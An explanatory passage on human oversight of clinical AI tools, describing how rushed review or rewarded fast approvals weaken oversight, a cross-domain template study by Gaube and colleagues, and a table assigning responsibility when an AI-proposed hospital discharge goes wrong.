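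A failure in one row can make the others ineffective. A skilled physician with full authority provides little oversight if she has only ten seconds to review each order. The framework also mentions willingness to intervene, which a hospital can weaken by rewarding fast approvals.

Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people were formally in charge of oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. The template can therefore help identify gaps on paper, but the researchers have not yet shown that filling those gaps prevents harm.

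The same approach can help a hospital decide who should answer for a failure. Suppose the machine proposes to discharge a man, the physician approves, and he has a heart attack at home. The hospital should ask who could have prevented the error:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The company knew that its forecasts were too low for people with diabetes and didn't tell the hospital | The company |
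| The hospital's own checks showed the error, but nobody acted on them | The team in charge of monitoring |
| Managers set the loss for an event at home too low | The managers |
| The physician had ten seconds to review the order | Whoever set her workload |
| She noticed that he looked grey, had time to act, and approved the discharge anyway | The physician |
| The estimate and the decision were both sound, and he was one of the few such patients who have an event | Nobody, though the hospital still owes him care and an explanation |

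Courts may divide legal liability differently, and several rows can apply to the same case. The hospital should therefore keep the same kind of record that a court needs for overrides, and also record how long the physician had to decide. Otherwise, her name on the approval may be the only clear evidence.
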